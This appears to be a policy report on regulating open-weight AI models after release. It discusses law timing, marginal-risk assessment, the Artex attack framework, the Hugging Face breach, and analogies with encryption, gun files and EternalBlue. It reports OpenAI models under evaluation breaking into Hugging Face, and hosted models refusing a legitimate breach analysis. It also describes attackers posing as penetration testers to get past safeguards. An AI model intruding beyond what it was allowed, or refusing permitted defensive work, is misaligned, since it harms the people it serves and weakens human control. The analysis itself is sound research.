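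How much distillation contributes is disputed. The White House memorandum argued that distilled models do well on selected benchmarks but do not match the full performance of the original. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusation of distillation. But an independently developed model could also be weak at cyber attacks, so the results are poor evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that distilled models are no longer consistently inferior, citing the cyber ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as an example.

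Whether rivals catch up mainly through distillation or through their own work matters to regulators, because a developer cannot distil a model it cannot query. Restricting a hosted model to a few vetted customers also delays its substitutes if distillation is the main route, but does little to slow rivals that rely mostly on their own work. GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview's ability at exploits within five months, although Mythos Preview was never on general sale. This is only weak evidence that rivals rely mostly on their own work, since Z.ai could have learned from other strong models that were on sale, such as GPT-5.5.

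### Laws that take effect after the capability has spread

These measurements make it possible to estimate which capabilities a new law can restrict. Suppose a legislature passes a law that becomes binding 24 months later, and the open-weight lag is six months. A capability that first appears in a hosted model when the law passes will be openly available six months later, so the law will become binding 18 months too late to restrict it.

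In general, if the law binds in month *T* and the lag is *L* months, a capability that first appears in month *a* is openly available from month *a* + *L*. The law can restrict it only if that is later than *T*, or

*a* > *T* − *L*

With the numbers above, the law can restrict only capabilities that first appear after month 18. One that appears in month 20 becomes openly available in month 26, so the law can limit access to it for two months. For capabilities that appear in month 24 or later, it can limit access for the full six months.

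The law restricts a capability only if the capability first appears after the month shown in the table. Negative numbers are months before the law passed.

| Time from passage to binding | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| 12 months | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 24 months | 21 | 18 | 14 |

The delays before real laws take effect span most of this range. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's RAISE Act will take about a year. The European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only two years after the Act entered into force. None of these laws is a simple ban on release, but a ban with the same timetable would miss the same capabilities.

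The calculation treats the lag as fixed, but substitutes arrive at uncertain times. If they arrived at a constant rate with an average wait of six months, the chance of still having no open-weight equivalent in month 24 would be about 2 per cent for a capability from month 0, 14 per cent for one from month 12, and 37 per cent for one from month 18. A constant rate overstates the chance of a very early substitute, because rivals need time to train a model, but the cut-off at month 18 is certainly less sharp than the formula implies.

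The lag that matters is also that of developers outside the law's reach. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the hosted leaders, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. An American ban on publishing weights would stop models like Ergo but leave the lag at about three months. With a delay of 24 months, such a law could restrict only capabilities that appeared after month 21.

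A late law is still useful because it applies to each new capability that appears after it becomes binding. Moving the start date from month 24 to month 12 is a one-time gain that brings one more year of new capabilities under the law. Lengthening the lag before a capability spreads from six months to eight, for example by making distillation harder, gives regulators two more months with every later capability.

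## Reports of how released models have been used

The open-weight lag measures how soon people can download a capability, but not what they do with it. To judge a release by its results, a regulator has to estimate its marginal risk, but few reports of misuse contain enough information to make that estimate.

### What a report must contain to show added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models:

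1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A demonstration that a model can write a convincing scam email covers only part of the first step. Criminals already send such emails, and filters can catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. The demonstration therefore does not show that publishing the model would lead to more fraud. An analyst can also compare publishing the model with hosting it, but must then allow for people getting past the host's safeguards.

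Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the danger to society, though they were not necessarily wrong.

The team then assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models on their own code, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable and saw no easy defence. Later that year, Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) that voice-cloning scams fell in between, because the models had improved but it was unclear how well existing defences would cope.

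Kapoor and colleagues made clear that the low rating for software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and paying to use them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can now build complete exploits, so a regulator cannot simply reuse a rating from February 2024.

### The cyber attacks of autumn 2026

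Much of the evidence from autumn 2026 concerns Artex, a free program that directs AI agents through a cyber attack. Artex is not itself a model, and Cox (2026) explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that users connect whichever language model they prefer. Its Chinese developer published it on GitHub in August and took it down in October, saying that criminals were misusing it, but other people kept distributing copies.

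On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state hackers were using Artex, and that some intrusions had gained privileged access in under three hours (Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

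On 5 December, the FBI followed with a broader warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau called Artex one example of a wider shift to largely automated cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

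Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Companies filed 303 reports in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about a fivefold rise in the daily rate.

These figures are only a rough guide to the number of attacks. One breach at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, but the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, as Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) points out. The headline total of 260 million people, about twice the country's population, counts many people more than once.

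The warnings and figures differ in how much they reveal about the AI models involved.

| Evidence | What happened | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| FBI alert, 13 November (Greig) | Attackers ran Artex on systems they controlled | Mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family |
| Amazon study, 13 November (Greig) | Groups linked to China stole keys to AI services | Models reached with stolen keys |
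| NCSC statement, 24 November (Martin) | AI-assisted attacks rose from September | "Cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", with no split between them |
| Japan's breach reports, to 16 October (Nippon.com) | Reports rose sharply in October | None named; AI probably helped in many cases |
| FBI warning, 5 December (Skinner) | Campaigns hit several sectors worldwide | None named |

### Open-weight models and stolen access

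The FBI's finding about DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, is the strongest evidence against open-weight models. The bureau attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when users described their work as penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Attackers who claimed to be doing penetration testing did not need to remove safeguards.

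However, DeepSeek also sells hosted access, and the finding does not show which attackers ran their own copies and which paid a host. Publication of the weights played no part in attacks made through DeepSeek's own service, and DeepSeek could have closed those attackers' accounts. Publication did make it possible for other companies to host the model, but those companies could also cut attackers off. No host could cut off attackers who ran private copies.

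The Amazon study clearly involves hosted access, because the thieves used stolen keys to pay for AI computing that searched for more keys. The resellers the NCSC mentioned also sell access to models on other people's servers. These attackers wanted hosted access even though they could have downloaded a model for free, perhaps because the hosted models were better or because they lacked the hardware to run their own. A ban on publishing weights would not have stopped them, although better protection of keys might have.

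The NCSC judged that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools gave them no new abilities, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools also generated a lot of network activity, which made them easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. This adds harm if it leads to more successful intrusions, even if a skilled person could have carried out each one by hand.

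Artex also shows a weakness of testing before release, because no safety test of a model published before August 2026 could have included it. Once a model is released, only a host can adapt its safeguards to such a tool.

### Sexual images made with open models

Sexual abuse imagery is the longest-running harm from published weights. Kapoor and colleagues found that, by early 2024, people had been using open image models for about two years to make vast numbers of sexual images of others without their consent.

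The evidence of marginal risk is stronger for faked sexualised images because the older methods are well known. People had long made them with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used simpler AI techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made it possible to fine-tune a model on one particular person, and once somebody shares that model, people with no technical skill can use it. Users can also easily get round the safeguards of a downloaded image model.

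Investigators can also see the harm from AI-generated images of child sexual abuse without access to the offender's computer, because the images circulate. Kapoor and colleagues warned that such images might overwhelm the police, who may have to work out whether a picture shows a real child in danger.

Restrictions introduced after release can do little to control the models already released. Many run on a laptop or even a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues concluded that preventing their spread was generally not feasible. Better safeguards in new models also help little, because offenders can keep using the old ones. A rule on new image models could still limit further improvements in realism or ease of use.

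Restrictions on distribution are more promising. Victims have no equivalent of patching a software flaw, but websites can remove models fine-tuned for abuse, and social media companies can remove the images. Stop NCII, a non-profit, coordinates such removals across platforms. Legislators can punish people who make or share the images, whichever model they used. Kapoor and colleagues considered a crackdown on the specialised models feasible and justified, but were unsure how well laws would work against people using anonymous or encrypted channels.

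### Defence with a downloaded model

After OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. They had more than 17,000 recorded events to review, many containing real attack commands, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Z.ai had published the model's weights only a month earlier.

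Published weights clearly helped a defender in this case when hosted models failed. But the benefit of a release, like its harm, depends on the alternatives. A host could give vetted investigators a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did for its Mythos 5 partners. That would have avoided the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send records containing its credentials to another company. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed keeping data confidential by not sharing it with other companies among the benefits of open weights.

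Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, but it said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and vetting a capable model to run on their own servers. This is harder for a small organisation without suitable hardware.

Defenders also benefit because hosted models are still better than open-weight ones. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* think companies that use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws may be ahead of attackers using open-weight ones. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, instead expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both views could be right, since a better model does little for a company that takes months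 to install patches.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Counting attacks that used open-weight models does not show how many would have happened without them. Suppose 80 out of 100 attacks used an open-weight model. Open weights added only 20 attacks if 60 of the 80 would otherwise have been carried out with stolen access to a hosted model, but added all 80 if none of the attackers had an alternative.

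Researchers would normally use a comparison group to estimate the difference a model's release made, but published weights are available almost everywhere at once. South Korea, for example, cannot serve as a country without GLM-5.3 to compare with Japan. Comparing breach reports before and after the release does not work well either, because Artex and GLM-5.3 both appeared in August 2026, before the rise in Japanese breach reports. The FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek models, which is some evidence against blaming GLM-5.3 for the rise, but it does not show how much of the rise DeepSeek caused.

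It can also be hard to identify which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI later found that a research model it had never released was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If OpenAI had not come forward, somebody might well have recorded the incident as suspected misuse of open weights.

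Private use is even harder to count, because no developer has a record of it. Lists of incidents compiled from developers' reports will therefore overrepresent hosted models. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, and there are probably many more behind firewalls. The people who left their panels exposed may also be less careful than those who did not, and may use different models.

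The benefits of private use are just as hard to see. If a hospital uses a downloaded model to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to report.

Investigators could improve the records by noting, for each attack, which model the attacker used, who was running it, and whether the attacker had first tried another model and been refused or had their account closed. Cases in which a host banned an attacker would be especially informative. The marginal effect of hosting restrictions would be small if most banned attackers quickly moved to a private copy and carried on, but large if most gave up or became much slower.

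### Modest harm so far, and rare catastrophes

One could reasonably conclude from the available evidence that, apart from sexual imagery, open-weight models have so far added a modest amount of harm. The NCSC considers nearly all the attacks it has seen preventable. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

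Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they are less useful as evidence about current models. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable weapons to sophisticated ones, which may delay their use of AI even when a suitable model is free.

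But a short record without a catastrophe would look much the same whether the risk was zero or worryingly high. The most capable open-weight models are very recent, so their record is particularly short. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

Suppose that publishing a model as capable as GLM-5.3 creates a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of the first three months passing without one is then about 98.7 per cent. Someone who began by thinking this risk and no risk equally likely should still give the 5 per cent figure a probability of 49.7 per cent after those three months. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower that probability only to about 37 per cent, and nobody could withdraw the published weights if the risk turned out to be real.

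The same arithmetic means that the absence of catastrophes so far cannot refute an exaggerated fear of them. People who want to restrict open weights because of the risk of rare catastrophes therefore need other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning, and a plausible account of how an attacker would use it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts' main difficulty is that they have not thought of many of the events that could happen, a problem that arises before they estimate probabilities. The researchers propose generating catastrophic scenarios systematically and refining them.

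In October 2026, Casper, who has worked on filtering dangerous training data, and several colleagues wrote a pre-mortem for Harvard's Belfer Center. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what could have caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments at different stages of a model's life might contribute, and includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

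Including distributors matters particularly for open weights. After the developer has lost control of a model, a hosting site still decides whether to carry it and whether to keep carrying versions that others have altered. If a distributor's mistake could contribute to an attack, a regulator still has someone to regulate even when a rule on the developer has become moot.

Writing the predictions down beforehand also guards against hindsight. After a major attack, opponents of open weights would probably blame the model's publication, and supporters would say the attacker could have used something else. Both sides could check their explanations against the predictions. But the predictions cover how an attack would happen, not how likely it is, so a regulator deciding whether to allow the next release still has to estimate that separately.

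## Comparisons with encryption, gun files and leaked hacking tools

Capable open-weight models have existed for only a few years, but governments have been trying for longer to control other files that anyone can copy. American officials lost control of strong encryption software in 1991, designs for a printable gun in 2013, and a set of government hacking tools in 2017. Enough time has passed to see which goals officials could still pursue after each loss.

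### Encryption software

In 1991, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use and share it within the country, but they needed a State Department licence to send it abroad. The aim was to keep foreign users from adopting codes that American intelligence agencies could not break.

That June, the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending it to friends to upload. One posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists used all over the world. Another put it on Usenet, a system of discussion groups, and labelled it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Usenet servers copied postings to one another across borders, so the label could not keep the program in the United States. By September 1992, volunteers had helped produce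 a much stronger version in ten foreign languages, according to Zimmermann (2021).

Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over the spread of his program, PGP, abroad. They decided in January 1996 not to bring charges, his lawyer announced (Dubois (1996), in *News Release*). Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular.

The export rule was now moot for PGP, but the government could still enforce it against companies that sold software. Through most of the 1990s, American firms shipped foreign customers versions of their web browsers with encryption keys short enough for an attacker to find by trying every one. The rule delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for years after any determined person could download it. It also did lasting damage, because many websites went on supporting the weak versions. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could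 trick some modern browsers into using them.

Courts almost never reviewed export decisions, so a constitutional claim was about the only way to challenge one, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student, made such a claim. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code is a form of speech and struck down the controls on it. The court later withdrew that ruling so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the controls before the panel decided.

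The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) set out new rules that let companies export any encryption product to businesses, individuals and other non-government users without a licence, and sell widely available retail products even to foreign governments. Ten years after PGP came out, the United States had given up on denying strong encryption to the rest of the world. It kept some oversight of the companies selling it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) revised their reporting duties.

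Police and intelligence agencies still wanted to read suspects' messages, so they turned to the companies and devices that handled them. In 2013 an American court ordered the email provider Lavabit to hand over its encryption keys, and its founder closed the service. In 2016 another court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order until the FBI found another way in. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after the government secretly ordered it to provide access. Britain can also jail people who refuse to reveal a password.

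All these measures need a company, a device or a suspect within the government's reach, so they do not work against someone abroad who encrypts a file with PGP and keeps the key. But most people use whatever encryption their phone or messaging service provides, so governments can still gain a great deal from orders to companies.

### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic handgun, on 5 May 2013. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could use them to make the gun's parts. Three days later the State Department demanded that Wilson remove the files for the Liberator and nine other designs, arguing that putting them online could amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. By then, people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*.

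Wilson complied, but Popular Science (2013) reported that copies remained on the file-sharing site Pirate Bay and that many of the downloads had come from Mega, a hosting service in New Zealand. After so many downloads, the department had no realistic chance of recovering the files, although many of the people who downloaded them were probably just curious, and the count doesn't measure how many made a gun.

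Lawyers argued about the same files for another eight years. Defense Distributed sued the State Department and lost the early rulings, but in April 2018 the department reached a tentative settlement that would have let the company post its files again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *3D-Printed Guns*. The government planned to move such files to the Commerce Department's more lenient export rules, but a court blocked the move. The move took effect in May 2021, after an appeals court lifted the injunction, according to Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021).

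The Commerce rules generally don't apply to published material, but they do cover some gun files posted online. The campaign group Everytown objects in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* that the rules cover only those files that are "ready for insertion" into a machine. Someone can therefore avoid the rules by publishing a design that needs one more conversion step, much as Microsoft published DialoGPT without its last piece of code.

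States went further. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give printable gun code to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). A federal appeals court rejected Defense Distributed's free-speech challenge in February 2026 because the company had not described its code in enough detail for judges to decide whether the First Amendment protected it (Bloomberg Law, *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case*, 2026). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take up the question.

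### Rules on making guns and selling parts

Legislators also began to regulate the guns themselves. By 2023 California required a state manufacturer's licence to print a gun, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023). ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that about a third of the states now ban or regulate ghost guns, which are home-made guns without serial numbers. A 2022 federal rule requires companies that sell gun kits and unfinished parts to obtain licences, mark their products with serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds.

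Rules on parts have also faced constitutional challenges. The Supreme Court upheld the 2022 rule in March 2025, but considered only whether the agency had the authority to write it. In August 2026 a Texas judge found that the rule violated the right to bear arms. The judge blocked it only for Defense Distributed and the members of one gun-rights group, and only for some of the company's products, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

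The evidence on whether these rules work is mixed. Nationally, police reported recovering about 1,600 home-made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. In California, recoveries of ghost guns used in crimes fell by 37 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). That is encouraging, since the files stayed online throughout. However, these recoveries fell by 17 per cent in 2025, when gun killings in the state fell by 19 per cent, so criminals may have been using fewer guns of every kind. Neither set of figures separates printed guns from those assembled from kits.

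The newest laws apply to 3D printers. New York enacted one in May 2026 that will require printers sold in the state to compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse anything too similar. The requirement begins in 2029, or later if an expert panel finds that the technology is not ready. Barros Farrar points out in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that many gun parts resemble pipes and hooks, so a strict filter would block innocent designs. Bill Decker, who chairs a 3D-printing trade association, told the Associated Press that the association supports the laws but that "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

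California's version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a technical standard that shows such blocking is feasible. The state then has up to two years to write guidance, and sellers must comply a year after that. If the standard is published by July 2027, sellers might therefore not have to comply until mid-2030. If no standard exists by July 2029, the state can stop looking for one, and the requirement may never take effect.

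Both laws apply to sales, not to printers people already own. Decker estimates that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million. If the required technology had existed in 2013, a law passed then would have covered nearly all the printers used over the following decade. Regulating the equipment a file needs, instead of the file itself, can therefore also come too late.

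### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. No licensing law governed it. The agency relied on secrecy, which meant not telling Microsoft about the flaw.

A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's tools and began leaking some in 2016. By early January 2017 it had posted screenshots listing more of the tools by code name, but had not released their code. According to emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017), the screenshots gave the NSA at least 96 days to warn Microsoft before the files came out. The agency did warn the company, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

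| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking anything. It infected more than 230,000 machines, according to Virus Bulletin (2018). British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

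The warning was still valuable. EternalBlue did not work on computers with the March patch, and if Microsoft had learned of the flaw only from the leak, it would have had 28 days to write, test and distribute a fix before the attack. Producing the patch took up most of the 96 days, which left less time to install it.

The patch's limit was that thousands of organisations had to install it. If owners had done so at a constant rate, taking 30 days on average, about 14 per cent of the computers would still have been vulnerable after 59 days and about 5 per cent after 90 days. A worm can get into an organisation through just a few vulnerable machines, and those that stay unpatched longest are often the hardest to take offline, such as hospital equipment. Some owners had no patch to install until after WannaCry struck, because Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP for the general public.

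A stronger warning might have helped. International Business Times notes that the NSA never made clear to the public how dangerous the flaw was. Secrecy made sense before Microsoft released its patch in March, because an announcement would have shown other attackers where to look. But Russo observes that the patch effectively disclosed the flaw, since attackers can study a patch to find out what it repairs. After that, the NSA's silence mainly kept the people who had to install the patch from knowing how urgent it was.

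Some computers remained unpatched even after WannaCry. About six weeks later, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. NotPetya also used stolen passwords, so it could reach patched computers on the same network. The United States later charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry but could not arrest him. EternalBlue is still easy to download nine years later, but it now works only on computers that have not been updated.

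### Where control moved

In all three cases governments lost the power to keep the file from a determined person, and put more effort into controlling something else.

| File | What officials could no longer do | Where they turned | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Deny strong encryption to foreigners | Service providers, devices and passwords | Users who hold their own keys |
| Liberator designs | Keep the designs from anyone who wants them | Possession, manufacture, parts and printers | Printers already sold, and court challenges |
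| EternalBlue | Keep the tool from criminals and other states | The vulnerable computers | Owners who install patches late or never |

On a simple account, control moves from the file to its use, the physical things it requires, or the targets it threatens. EternalBlue fits this account well. Patching the targets helped most, while punishing the attackers did little because they were out of reach.

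Printable guns fit this pattern only partly. Legislators turned to regulating possession, manufacture and parts, but they also kept trying to restrict the files. Thirteen years after the Liberator came out, New York made it a crime to distribute gun-printing code. The Liberator fired a single shot, while later designs include semi-automatic weapons. Because designs keep improving, a law against sharing files may slow the spread of better guns even though it cannot undo the Liberator's release. Similarly, a testing rule still applies to a developer's next model.

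Encryption fits the account worst. The software ran on any personal computer, so there was no special equipment to control, and the United States did not restrict its domestic use. Officials turned instead to the companies that carry people's messages. They also partly changed their minds about the goal, because banks and shops needed strong encryption to do business online. PGP's spread abroad weakened the case for the export rule, but pressure from industry and the courts also helped to relax it.

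The outcome depended on whether using the file to cause harm still required something that officials could identify and regulate. The hacking tools leaked in 2017 relied on a flaw that one company could repair. Gun files required a kit or a printer, and people often used encryption through a messaging company. Where officials had nothing like this to regulate, as with a careful PGP user abroad, they had no good substitute for controlling the file.

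These cases cannot show how often controls on files fail, because each is known for a file that escaped. As far as anyone knows, governments have kept detailed designs of modern nuclear weapons out of general circulation for decades, a success that a study of escaped files would leave out. All three cases involve the United States, whose constitution gives unusually strong protection to both speech and gun ownership. The cases are better evidence of what officials can still try after a file escapes, and of how long it takes them. Eight years passed between the Liberator's release and a settled export rule for its files.

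### How AI models differ

Running a large AI model takes far more equipment than using any of these files did. PGP ran on an ordinary computer in 1991, and some 3D printers now cost a few hundred dollars, but a model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling the hardware for the largest models than they had with encryption or printed guns. The growth in 3D printers suggests that governments should act soon, because the chips will spread too and the models that fit on home computers keep improving.

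Models are also general-purpose. A 3D printer can be programmed to look for gun parts by their shape, but the same model weights can be used to write an accounting program or malware. A ban on possessing the weights would therefore affect every legitimate user, as a ban on possessing encryption software would have. Potential targets are also harder to protect. One patch stopped EternalBlue because it exploited one flaw, whereas an AI model can be used to search for new flaws after each repair. A model with biological capabilities also creates dangers that no software company can fix.

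Finally, people can make a published model more capable. Volunteers improved PGP and enthusiasts improved printable guns, but EternalBlue became less useful as owners patched their computers. A model could become less dangerous as defences improve, or more dangerous as people add training and tools. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training an existing base model, and others with enough skill and computing power can do the same with published weights. Attackers can also connect an old model to a new program such as Artex. Regulators who accepted a model's risk at release would therefore have to keep checking whether the defences against it were still good enough.

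## Evidence on controls that work after release

When regulators cannot recall a model, they can still control other things that people need in order to do harm with it. Whichever model they have, people cannot build an engineered virus without DNA or exploit a computer flaw that the owner has already fixed. Six kinds of control work without getting the released model back, though each has a narrower goal than keeping the model from everyone.

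| Control | Goal | Who must comply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the next model | Limit how much stronger freely available models become | Developers that still have custody | A developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent |
| Limits on chips and hosting | Slow new training and stop large-scale misuse | Chip sellers and cloud companies | Smuggling, rental abroad, fake accounts, private hardware |
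| Download sites and procurement | Make dangerous models harder to get and keep them out of public bodies | Hosting sites and government suppliers | Copies on other sites |
| Offences and liability | Deter misuse and carelessness, and compensate victims | Users and businesses | Offenders who are anonymous, abroad or broke |
| Screening of DNA orders | Keep dangerous DNA from people who should not have it | DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines | Providers that do not screen, and sequences the tools miss |
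| Faster software repair | Remove the flaws that attackers exploit | Software makers and computer owners | Patches that arrive late or that nobody installs |

Researchers have measured DNA screening and software repair in some detail. The evidence on the other four comes mostly from a few cases.

### Rules for the next model

A rule on future releases cannot affect copies of models already released. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal and favours open weights, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

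A single government will often struggle to meet the second condition. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. An American ban would leave those models available.

According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), Beijing has authority over the developers that matter most but has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers thought had settled the question, but Webster notes that the speech also called for "security and controllability". A Chinese limit on dangerous releases would probably slow the spread of capabilities more than any American law, and would also make an American law more useful.

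Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Honest users would probably benefit from a good alternative to models with weak safeguards. Attackers would still choose whichever model helped them most, so the policy would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Chips and cloud hosts

Limits on chip sales can slow the training of stronger models, and checks by cloud companies can stop some large-scale misuse of models that are already public.

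There is fairly good evidence that chip controls cause delay. Moonshot reportedly expects longer gaps between its releases if it loses access to overseas chips. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that such controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Controls may also become less effective over time because they encourage the targeted firms to develop the technology themselves. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

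Developers can also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. According to Stout, the White House alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. The Commerce Department's November licensing rule addresses this kind of remote access.

For models that are already public, limits on computing power mainly affect the scale of misuse. AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 a run with GLM-5.2, and no plausible limit would stop somebody from buying that much computing power. Ten thousand such attacks would cost $460,000 and use a trillion tokens, and a cloud company is much more likely to notice a customer of that size. A company that runs the model for its customers can inspect their requests, while one that only rents out chips may know little beyond how busy the chips are.

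Hosts have a mixed record of spotting customers who hide. Stout reports that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a heavy legitimate user might have. Anthropic could connect the accounts because they were all on its service. An attacker using a downloadable model could spread the work over several competing hosts, none of which would see the whole campaign unless they shared information. Attackers with stolen keys would also look like the keys' owners.

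### Where export controls can still act

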